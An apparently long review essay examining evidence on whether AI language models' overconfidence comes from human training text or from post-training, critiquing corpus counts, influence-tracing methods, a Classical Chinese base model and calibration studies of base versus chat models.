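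They then put MMLU questions to the same six commercial models as in their role experiment and ranked the markers by how often each appeared in the answers. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of markers and asks whether the more common one in the corpus is also the more common one in the answers:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

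The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the pairs were in the same order, compared with half by chance. The values for percentages were lower and more varied, from 0.06 to 0.47.

These correlations are weak evidence for Ulmer and colleagues' conclusion that training text biases how models express uncertainty, though the conclusion may well be true. "May" is more common than "incontrovertibly" in practically all English, so anyone who writes ordinary English would produce a positive correlation, even without having read any of the four corpora. A stronger test would check whether a model's choice of markers matches its own training text better than other text, or better than the answers of people who took the same quiz do.

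Models asked to give their confidence as a number tend to choose a round one between 80% and 100%. In the Pile, Zhou and colleagues found peaks at every multiple of 5 and 10, with particularly high ones at 50%, 95% and 100%. These peaks give models plenty of round numbers to copy, but they don't explain why models so rarely give 50%, which is common in text and would often be more accurate. Most percentages in text don't express confidence at all, but describe things like cotton content, discounts and the width of a web page.

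The instruction datasets are potentially more important, because they contain the example answers that models imitate in post-training. Ulmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all except Tülu 3. If these counts are right, a model could learn from imitation to use more boosters than hedges, before any human rater has expressed a preference.

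Their word list makes this hard to judge. It counts "will", "should", "have to", "fact", "evidence" and "in conclusion" as boosters, so "you will need two eggs" in a recipe adds to the certainty total. It also counts "likely" as a booster, although in many sentences it is a hedge. In every collection except Aya, most of the markers were words that the list classes as neutral or ambiguous, such as "can". The researchers advise some caution for that reason.

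All large counts are somewhat unreliable because the words they count don't always express certainty or hedging. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), which compared the language of human and machine persuaders, reports that its booster list may have been unreliable because it included words such as "so", "right" and "well". Yang and Guo give similar examples. "Show" expresses certainty in "the results show" but not in "show all work", and "could" is a hedge in "could also be a result of" but not in "could not predict". They could check every hit by hand because they had only 1.3 million words, but nobody can do that for a training corpus of several trillion.

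### People who don't know rarely reply

Another argument is that training text misleads models through what it leaves out. People who don't know the answer to a question online usually don't reply, so the text contains few admissions of ignorance, even if everyone who does reply is honest.

Suppose 100 people read a question on a forum. Ten know the answer and post it, five have a fair idea and post it with a hedge, and the other 85 have no idea and post nothing. The thread now contains fifteen answers, a third of them hedged, and no "I don't know", although that would have been the honest reply for 85 of the readers. A model trained on such threads learns that an answer follows a question. When it is given a question it can't answer, it can imitate only the people who posted answers, because those who didn't know left no text to learn from.

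In the Stack Exchange counts, answers contained about twice as many hedges as questions did, so people with partial knowledge evidently do post. This rules out a crude version of the argument, in which only confident people reply. The counts fit a narrower version, in which answers express doubt but don't admit plain ignorance. Those admissions appear in the questions, where "I'm sure it's a simple error" is typical. Doubtful uses of "100%" were also nearly twice as common in questions as in answers (14 against 8 in a small sample). Training text from these sites therefore contains many admissions of ignorance, but mostly from people asking questions, whereas an assistant's role is to answer them.

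Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which people had to answer, also offers some support. Participants admitted that about a third of their answers were pure guesses. So high a share seems unlikely on a forum, where people can stay silent.

None of this properly tests the argument. Zhou and colleagues did not count "I don't know", and counting posts cannot show how many readers moved on without replying. One could test the argument by comparing forums with transcripts of interviews and trials, where people have to say something when asked. If the argument is right, the transcripts should contain many more admissions of ignorance, and a base model should admit ignorance more readily when continuing a transcript than when continuing a forum thread, even if the question is the same.

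If the argument holds, it supports the view that models overstate their certainty without copying overstatement from people. The people who replied may have been exactly as sure as they had reason to be. The model goes wrong because it replies to every question with the same certainty, including questions it has little reason to be sure about.

### Counting without checking

A count of certainty markers can't show overconfidence, because it doesn't measure whether the claims are true. Suppose two forums each contain 1,000 answers that begin with "I'm sure", and 950 are right on the first forum but only 600 on the second. A keyword search gives the same result for both, though only the writers on the second forum overstate what they know. Similarly, a corpus full of hedges could come from people who are too modest or from people who should hedge even more.

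Plain statements make the problem worse because they contain no boosters or hedges to count. A textbook and a conspiracy website may both consist almost entirely of plain statements and have similar counts.

To show that people overstate their certainty in writing, researchers would have to sample claims from the text, check whether each is true, and compare the accuracy of boosted, plain and hedged claims with what readers take each form to mean. None of these studies did so. Stack Exchange would be a reasonable place to start, because users' votes and the answer accepted by the person who asked give a rough indication of quality. Laboratory studies do check every answer, but participants don't choose the subjects. Both accuracy and confidence could be much higher when people write about subjects they chose themselves.

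## Tests on models whose training text is known

Two studies from 2026 give more direct evidence on whether training text changes what a model does, which counting words in a corpus can't show. One takes the confidence that existing models express and traces it back to documents in their training text. The other trains a new model on text the researchers chose.

### Tracing stated confidence to documents

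In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) looked for the training documents that influenced the confidence levels that several open models gave. Most of the models were from the OLMo family, whose training text is published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. The models answered about 4,800 questions and then gave the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that each answer was correct.

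TracVC, Xia and colleagues' method, searches the training text twice for each answer. The first search uses the question and the model's answer as its query and keeps the ten best matches, which should be about the same subject. The second uses the request for a probability and the number the model gave, and keeps ten texts on any subject that contain words like "confidence". Both searches rank texts by the words they share with the query. The researchers ran both searches separately on pretraining and post-training text.

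The next step estimates how much each text influenced the model. A text's gradient is the direction in which training would move the model's parameters to make that text more likely. If two texts have gradients that point the same way, training on one also makes the other more likely. TracVC therefore compares the gradient of each retrieved text with the gradient of the exchange, which consists of the question, the answer, the request for a probability and the stated number:

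influence = (text gradient · exchange gradient) / (length of text gradient × length of exchange gradient).

The score is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if training on the text would make the exchange less likely. Ten texts of each kind give 100 pairs per question, and the final measure is

ratio = pairs in which the content-related text scored higher / pairs in which the confidence-related text scored higher.

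Xia and colleagues take a ratio below 1 as a sign that a model imitates how people express certainty instead of drawing on what it learned about the subject.

| Model | Pretraining text | Post-training text | Both | Both, without the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Confidence-related texts won more than half of the comparisons only in OLMo2-13B, where they won 56%, equivalent to a ratio of 0.78. In OLMo2-7B they won 41%.

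The largest model had the lowest ratio, so greater size didn't help here. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up more superficial patterns of style. But the comparison includes very few models, and OLMo2-13B and OLMo2-7B differ in more than size. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that the 13B model trained on 5.6 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 4.05 trillion, and that the 13B model's peak learning rate was three times as high. The two 7B models also have different ratios, which size can't explain.

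Post-training moved the ratio in both directions. Preference training or later reinforcement learning raised it in OLMo-7B and in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, but not in either OLMo 2 model. Post-training rarely moved the ratio across 1, so Xia and colleagues suspect that pretraining determines whether a model's ratio is above or below 1.

In OLMo2-13B, the ratio was also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The model might draw on the subject matter when it has learned the subject and on generic phrasing when it hasn't, which is roughly what one would expect if its certainty were borrowed from its training text. But the smaller OLMo models didn't show this pattern.

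### Why influence scores are noisy

Influence scores estimate how a model would change if developers removed one text and trained it again. The calculation assumes that the model was trained until no small change to its parameters would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Retraining also produces a slightly different model each time. OLMo 2's pretraining text contains about three billion documents, so the effect of removing one could easily be too small to distinguish from that variation. A model may also learn a habit from a thousand documents together that it would not learn from any one of them alone.

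Researchers can check influence scores by retraining small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models, one on a whole corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the model with the full corpus learned it, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good influence score should rank them highly.

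The scores favored the right sentences on average but did much worse for single facts. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. Plain gradient similarity, the kind of score Xia and colleagues adapted, was the weakest of the three methods tested.

Sindlinger and colleagues also found that dividing by the length of the gradient, as TracVC does, favors very short texts. With the method they examined most closely, 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." If one of TracVC's two searches tends to find shorter texts than the other, that difference alone could shift the ratio.

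Another weakness is that TracVC scores only the texts its word search has already found. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), by two of TracVC's three creators, tests whether different methods of tracing training data agree. Word overlap predicted which of two texts a gradient method would rank higher with at most about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and predictions in the other direction were no better. Schoenegger and Roth advise against using one kind of method to select texts for the other. The documents that most influenced a model's confidence may therefore not have been among the twenty that TracVC compared.

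To search the pretraining text of all the OLMo models, Xia and colleagues used an index of Dolma 1.7, a public collection of mostly web text. But Walsh and colleagues report that about 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from another collection of web pages, and the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma* (2023) documentation lists a sample of an earlier version, 1.5, as the training text of the first OLMo-7B. Although the collections probably share many pages, some of the supposedly influential documents may never have been in the models' training text. The mismatch doesn't affect the post-training results, which put the three models in the same order.

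The conclusion depends on how the scores are combined. The single most influential text for a question was confidence-related more than half the time in both OLMo2-13B and OLMo-7B. But content-related texts scored higher, even in OLMo2-13B, when the comparison used the average score of each set of ten. Xia and colleagues chose the ratio partly because it is less sensitive to extreme scores, which is sensible, but a strong effect should have appeared with all three methods.

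### Influence is not overconfidence

The last column of the table shows that leaving out the number the model gave barely changed the results. This casts doubt on whether the ratio concerns stated confidence at all, although Xia and colleagues take it as evidence that their method is robust. The number is only a few tokens in an exchange that also contains a question, an answer and a request, so the ratio may mostly reflect which texts resemble the rest of the exchange. If so, it reveals little about why a model answered "0.9" rather than "0.6".

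The ratio also doesn't measure overconfidence, because it doesn't involve accuracy. A model that learned from generic texts to give every answer 70% confidence would have a low ratio, yet it would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of its answers were right. If another model drew its confidence from dozens of documents that repeat the same legend about the escape from Alcatraz, it would have a high ratio and be confidently wrong. A low ratio could come from copied overstatement or copied caution, since training on a text that contains "I have little confidence in this" could make a low confidence number more likely.

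Xia and colleagues conclude that models "may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified." That may well be true, and other evidence supports it. To show it with this method, they would have to compare the models' stated confidence with their accuracy and find that the answers most influenced by generic texts were also the most overconfident.

### A model trained only on Classical Chinese

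In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity until the early twentieth century. The corpus includes dynastic histories, Confucian and Buddhist works, medical texts and about 345,000 poems.

The model had no post-training, and people wrote its training text long before language models existed, so any habit of hedging in the model should come from human writing. This is harder to establish for present-day base models, whose training text often includes instruction data and machine-made examples.

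To see whether the model could tell real history from invented history, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where L is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. This is the exponential of the average log loss. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

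Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented ones and 92 that attached an invented detail to a real event. In one invented event, Emperor Taizong orders his general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. In one mixed prompt, Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying.

Average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones (2.39 times as high) and 133 for mixed ones. The real prompts appeared in full at most once in the training text, so the model hadn't simply memorized them. The groups' scores overlapped a good deal. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen invented event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one about 77% of the time.

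Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the model encodes historical facts. It probably does to some extent, but unusual wording would also raise perplexity. "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", from one of the real prompts, occurs 40 times in the corpus, while the phrase for conquering the Arabs never occurs. A model could also assign a low probability to the art of flying being mentioned at an examination without knowing any history. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) used invented statements with the same statistics for pairs of neighboring words as the real ones, a control that would help here.

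High perplexity isn't the same as doubt. The study's ordinary Classical Chinese prompts had an average perplexity of 229, far higher than that of the invented history, so a model that hedged whenever perplexity was high would hedge in the wrong places. The study also measured the perplexity of the prompts, not of the model's answers, and a prompt's perplexity doesn't determine whether the model can answer it correctly. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that lower perplexity did not predict higher factual accuracy in generated texts on scientific topics.

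### Hedging by formula

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the model expressed doubt about unfamiliar subjects. They sampled 30 to 50 responses to each question and searched them for phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These phrases appeared in 8.3% of the responses to familiar questions and 3.5% of the responses to unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a candid speaker would do.

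They think the model copied a formula of humility from the histories, in which officials often begin an answer with "This foolish minister does not know" and then answer confidently and in detail. A familiar question resembles those asked at court, so the model sometimes continues it with the formula. When asked what the internet is, the model had no such pattern to follow and produced a passage in the style of a Qing-dynasty directive about manufacturing quotas.

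The model seems to have inherited a way of speaking from its training text, though a modest one rather than an overconfident one. The minister who calls himself ignorant isn't reporting doubt, just as the teacher who says "might" to be polite isn't, and neither is a model that copies the minister. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the kind of text in the corpus and didn't test it by removing the formula and retraining the model.

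The statistics behind the reversal are weak. Chen and colleagues compared the two rates at seven points during training and obtained a p-value of 0.023, treating each point as a separate observation even though all seven came from the same training run. The result may be convincing evidence that the rates differed in that run, but it doesn't show that they would differ in others. The researchers did not correct for running several tests, and they rightly call the result suggestive. Their keyword search also can't distinguish a model that admits ignorance from one that tells a story about a general who did not know where the enemy was.

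More usefully, they found that on a small set of prompts, the perplexity ratio between invented and real events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 during training. But the model did not learn to hedge more on unfamiliar questions, where its hedging rate wavered between about 2% and 8%.

### English and Japanese models

Chen and colleagues checked whether the results held for other languages by repeating the tests on four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, and three Japanese models from the rinna family. None of these models had preference training. The perplexity tests used 30 prompts of each kind.

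| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, invented / real | Hedging, familiar questions | Hedging, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
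| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) notes that perplexity depends heavily on a model's training text, so the ratios are easier to compare across models than the perplexities. All the English models had higher perplexity on invented history than on real history, and the gap grew with model size. Among the Japanese models, only the largest showed this difference.

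No English or Japanese model hedged significantly more on one kind of question than on the other. The humility pattern therefore appeared only in Classical Chinese, where the evidence for it was already weak. As in Classical Chinese, the English and Japanese models showed no clear increase in hedging on unfamiliar questions.

That lack is hard to establish with so few questions. The English test had 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese test had five of each. Each question got 30 responses, so a Japanese rate of 0.7% is one response out of 150. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, did hedge more on unfamiliar questions (4.7% against 2.7%), and a test this small could easily miss a real difference of that size.

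Some of the prompts also gave the model little opportunity to express doubt. Given "The population of Mars is approximately", GPT-2 XL continued with 6.6 billion people. In ordinary text, a number nearly always follows those words, so a good predictor would produce one even if it had information that Mars is uninhabited. An interview question, to which "I don't know" is a normal reply, would have been a fairer test.

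Chen and colleagues claim that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. The low rates in the Japanese models fit this claim, since those models learned from web text and from Wikipedia, where hedging is rare. But the models also differ in size and training, and the researchers used different questions and lists of markers in each language. With only three bodies of text, many other explanations would fit the results equally well.

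### Does admitting ignorance require reinforcement learning?

The paper's broadest conclusion is that models don't learn to say "I don't know" from language modeling alone and need explicit training to do so, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training.

The first half of that conclusion has some support. None of the eight models, all trained to predict text, hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. This result is expected if log loss teaches a model to hedge where writers do.

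*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) offers better evidence of a gap between what a base model represents internally and what it expresses. It identifies patterns of internal activity in a base model that distinguish names the model knows from names it doesn't. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse to answer almost every question, and removing the pattern sharply reduced refusals. The base model therefore already had a signal for names it didn't know, and later training seems to have connected that signal to refusals.

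The study's design doesn't support the second half of the claim, that the missing ingredient is something like RLHF. None of the eight models received any, so the study can't show that it would have helped, or that nothing else would. Other methods have worked at least partly. In the earlier experiment by Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, the GPT-3 base model learned to hedge somewhat usefully from about 50 examples in its prompt. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) reports that a GPT-3 model can learn to state well-calibrated confidence in its own answers. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that models trained on SYNTH, an artificial corpus with markers of certainty written into it, learned to use those markers informatively from about 350 million parameters up, with no separate post-training.

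These results are compatible with a weaker claim, that a model needs some text or feedback in which expressions of doubt match the gaps in its own knowledge. Ordinary human writing provides little of that, but it may still provide enough for a large model. Chen and colleagues saw no change up to 1.56 billion parameters, so they consider it unlikely that models with seven billion or more would behave differently. Their Japanese results give reason to doubt that inference. If they had stopped at 336 million parameters, they would have concluded that Japanese models can't separate real history from invented history, but the next larger model could.

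Post-training doesn't guarantee that models express doubt where they should, either. The assistants that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right. But when a question lacked a key detail, so that any answer required guessing what the user meant, the assistants noted the gap or stated their assumption in only 27 of 471 answers.

The Classical Chinese model is well suited to testing some of these questions because it took only ten hours to train on a single graphics card. Researchers could remove the ministers' formulas from the corpus and retrain the model to see whether the extra hedging on familiar questions disappears. They could also post-train copies of the original model, some on examples of well-placed doubt and others with rewards for it, and compare how the copies answer questions about things their training text never mentions.

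## The same models before and after post-training

Since 2022, researchers have compared base models with the assistants built from them. Whether post-training appears to cause the overconfidence depends on which signal they measured.

### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest model's probabilities for the letters closely matched its accuracy. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

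In a quick side experiment, they gave the same kind of test to assistants that had been trained from these models on human preferences. The assistants' probabilities were badly calibrated, but one simple adjustment largely fixed them on three sets of questions. The adjustment, called temperature, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new p(A) = p(A)^(1/T) / Σ p(option)^(1/T), summed over all options.

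The temperature used, T = 2.5, turns a 95% to 5% split into 76% to 24%. The same adjustment applies to every question and never changes which option comes first, so it cannot add knowledge. The assistants' probabilities must still have contained much of the information about which answers were doubtful, even though they were too extreme.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on the same MMLU questions before and after post-training. The base model's confidence in each option generally matched the chance that the option was right, but the match was much worse after post-training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and post-training improved it a great deal. (OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions were in the post-training data.) Post-training therefore seems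 to have removed some errors that the model had copied from people, while making its probabilities less reliable.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, confirmed the loss of calibration in Llama 2 70B, then tested whether a post-trained model's stated confidence was better calibrated. Most developers did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers instead asked each question ten times and measured the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They compared this share with the probability the model stated when asked for its best guess. The table gives the calibration error of both measures.

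| Model | TriviaQA, sampled / stated | SciQ, sampled / stated | TruthfulQA, sampled / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

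The stated number had the smaller error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The paper's main claim, that stating confidence often halves the error, holds for several models on TriviaQA. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, ChatGPT's error barely changed until the researchers asked for four guesses with a probability for each, which cut it to 0.065. They took that idea from research showing that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

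These results do not show that post-training improves stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues didn't ask any base model for a number. Ten samples also give only a crude estimate of probability. If all ten agree, the estimate is 100%, and no temperature can lower it, since 1 raised to any power is 1. That may be why adjusting the temperature helped less here than it had with Anthropic's models, where exact probabilities were available.

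### Six models with and without the chat format

Assistants differ from base models in both their training and how people prompt them. A chat format wraps each message in markers that label it as the user's or the assistant's. Earlier comparisons changed the training and the format together. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a June 2026 paper by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, separates their effects by testing each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt given to the base model and once in the chat format. The researchers used MMLU questions and the probabilities of the four answer letters.

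| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | Error, base | Error, post-trained, plain prompt | Error, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

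On average, post-training raised the calibration error by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Accuracy also rose, by about 4 points from post-training and about 1 from the chat format. The chat format therefore accounts for a small part of the increase in calibration error, at least for token probabilities.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. After post-training, it is right 58% of the time and has an error of about 0.42, which is possible only if it gives its chosen letter close to 100% on nearly every question. (The paper describes scoring all four letters, but an always-certain model with the same accuracy would then have an error of only 0.21, so these figures appear to concern the chosen letter alone.) Before post-training, its confidence was within about 6 points of its accuracy.

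Even the base model's small calibration error may be mostly noise. Most of the reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had 285 questions, five for each MMLU subject. With so few questions split among ten confidence groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of several points.

### Stated confidence was poor from the start

The same researchers then measured the models' confidence in three ways. They asked whether a proposed answer was true and read the token probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a rating from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the average errors for the six models. Its last two columns differ in who appears to have given the answer.

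| Method | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Chat format, assistant's answer | Chat format, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Verbal rating | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude from results like these that post-training is the root of the problem, but their figures for stated percentages only partly support this. Nearly two-thirds of the finished assistants' average error was present before post-training. The base models' errors ranged from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B, although the same models' letter probabilities were good.

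These errors are not comparable with those in most other studies, because the test scores wrong options too. The researchers proposed all four options in turn and asked for the model's confidence in each. Only one option in four is right, so a model that answered "64%" every time would have an error of 0.39, the base models' average. Suppose another model states 90% for the right option and 40% for each wrong one. Its error would be

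(1/4 × 0.10) + (3/4 × 0.40) = 0.325,

even though it always prefers the right option and is slightly too modest about it. A high error here mainly means that a model fails to doubt wrong answers when someone puts them forward.

Wrong answers are still worth testing, since users often ask a model whether something false is true. But the score doesn't measure how overconfident a base model would be about answers it had chosen itself. In the comparison of 30 open models described earlier, Zhang and colleagues rated answers the models had chosen and found the same order, with smaller errors.

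Base models may state inaccurate percentages because people do. Another explanation is that they have little to go on, because few documents contain a multiple-choice question, a proposed answer and then an accurate percentage. The 2026 prompts also contained no solved examples. When Kadavath and colleagues had base models judge their own answers without examples in 2022, the probability of "true" was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With several examples, it was reasonably calibrated, so the models had the relevant information, but the prompt alone had not made clear what the format called for.

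The method used to get the percentages also makes them hard to trace to human habits. Instead of letting the model write a number, the researchers took the percentage with the highest probability after subtracting how much the model favored that percentage when no question was present. This sensibly corrects for short and common numbers, but it also removes some of any general preference for "90%", which is a habit a model might pick up from people.

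The base models' good scores for "true" also need a second look. The paper reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where 1 stands for right and 0 for wrong. Giving every option 25% would produce a perfect calibration error of zero and a Brier score of

(1/4 × 0.75²) + (3/4 × 0.25²) = 0.1875.

Gemma 3 4B's base version was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.02, but apparently because it gave nearly the same probability to every option. Its Brier score was 0.188. Llama 3.1 70B had a calibration error of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.099, and it distinguished right options from wrong ones.

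### More confidence in an answer of one's own

For the last two columns of that table, the researchers showed each model the same question and answer, either as something the assistant had just said or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 points for percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings.

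The researchers had supplied these answers themselves, placing all four options in the assistant's turn one after another, including options the model would never have chosen. Confidence in the four should total 100%. It totaled 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when they appeared as the assistant's answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The effect also appeared on math problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers presented as its own. Flattery would produce the opposite effect, since it would make a model agree more readily with the user.

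Some of the gap, however, might come from small differences in wording between the two prompts. For percentages and ratings, one used "your answer" and the other "the answer", and the opening instruction also differed.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own process because it assumes it would not have given an answer it doubted. This resembles the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. Kadavath and colleagues cited that work in 2022 and noted that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's. The chat format provides a way by labeling each message with its speaker.

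The habit could still come from human text, since people who have just stated an answer usually stand by it. One test would be to give a base model ordinary transcripts in which an answer is rated either by the person who gave it or by someone else. The 2026 study tested base models only without the chat format, so it can't show whether the habit was learned from conversations or in post-training.

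An older result fits the pattern. When Tian and colleagues had ChatGPT give its answer first and its probability in a separate turn, the error on TriviaQA was 0.131, compared with 0.068 when it gave both together. Separate turns also gave a higher error on the other two question sets.

When the prompt presented the answer as the user's, the post-trained models' stated percentages returned almost to the base models' level, and their verbal ratings became better than the base models'. The probability they assigned to "true" did not change in the same way. Much of the stated confidence that post-training adds may therefore depend on the answer looking like the model's own work.

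### Stage by stage

The developer of the OLMo 2 models released a version after each stage of post-training, so the stages can be compared. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested three versions of the 7B model on TriviaQA questions. They measured the average token probability of each answer, the probability the model stated, and how far ten sampled answers agreed in meaning.

| OLMo 2 7B after | Error of token probabilities | Error of stated numbers | Error of agreement among samples |
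|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | 0.163 | 0.300 | 0.258 |
| Preference training | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.197 |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 0.212 | 0.205 | 0.191 |

Token probabilities got worse at every stage, while stated numbers got better, so someone could cite one column to claim that post-training makes models more overconfident and the other to claim that it makes them less so. Tan and colleagues attribute the uneven quality of stated numbers to how well a model follows instructions, which would also help explain why base models are bad at stating them. But the error would also fall if a model kept stating the same high numbers while its accuracy improved, and the researchers do not give the accuracy at each stage.

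The base model's calibration appears only in a plot, where it is clearly better than that of all three later versions. The first stage of post-training therefore seems to have caused much of the decline in the calibration of token probabilities. This fits poorly with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, who expected imitation to preserve calibration and found that it largely did in a Mistral model. The two studies used different example answers and different measures, so both results could be right.

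The measure matters because the average of an answer's token probabilities is higher than the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.77, but the chance of producing all three is 0.41. Averaging will therefore overstate a model's confidence in a name when it gives the first word a low probability and the rest high ones.

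Even base models can look overconfident on this measure, at least when they score answers that another model wrote. Tan and colleagues gave each post-trained model's answers to its base model and used the base model's token probabilities instead. For OLMo 2 7B, this cut the error from 0.212 to 0.027 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.440 to 0.230 on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did no better on Natural Questions.

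The same paper retests Tian and colleagues' finding. Across five sets of questions and three post-trained models, stated numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities in 13 of 15 cases. Most of the calibration errors were still large, often above 0.25.

### Three ways to train on the same problems

Li, Du and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026). They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. Another received a reward whenever its final answer was right. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them, a method called on-policy distillation.

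They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. They tested whether confidence before the solution began predicted which problems the model would solve, and whether a vote among the most confident 10% of its finished solutions beat a vote among all of them. They did not measure calibration error.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
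|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rewards | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reward training made the model's confidence misleading before it began to reason. Its AUROC of 0.32 at that point means that it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. Perhaps it had learned to begin every solution in much the same way, so its first token revealed little about the problem. Once it had finished reasoning, its confidence was more informative than that of any other version. After distillation, confidence was informative early in a solution, but later the model became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones.

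These changes cannot all be sharpening. Sharpening stretches every probability in the same way, so it would leave the order of the answers roughly unchanged, but here the order changed, sometimes for the better. The study is limited because it covers one model and one subject, two of its four tests are sets of competition problems with very few questions, and the model it started from had already been through post-training.

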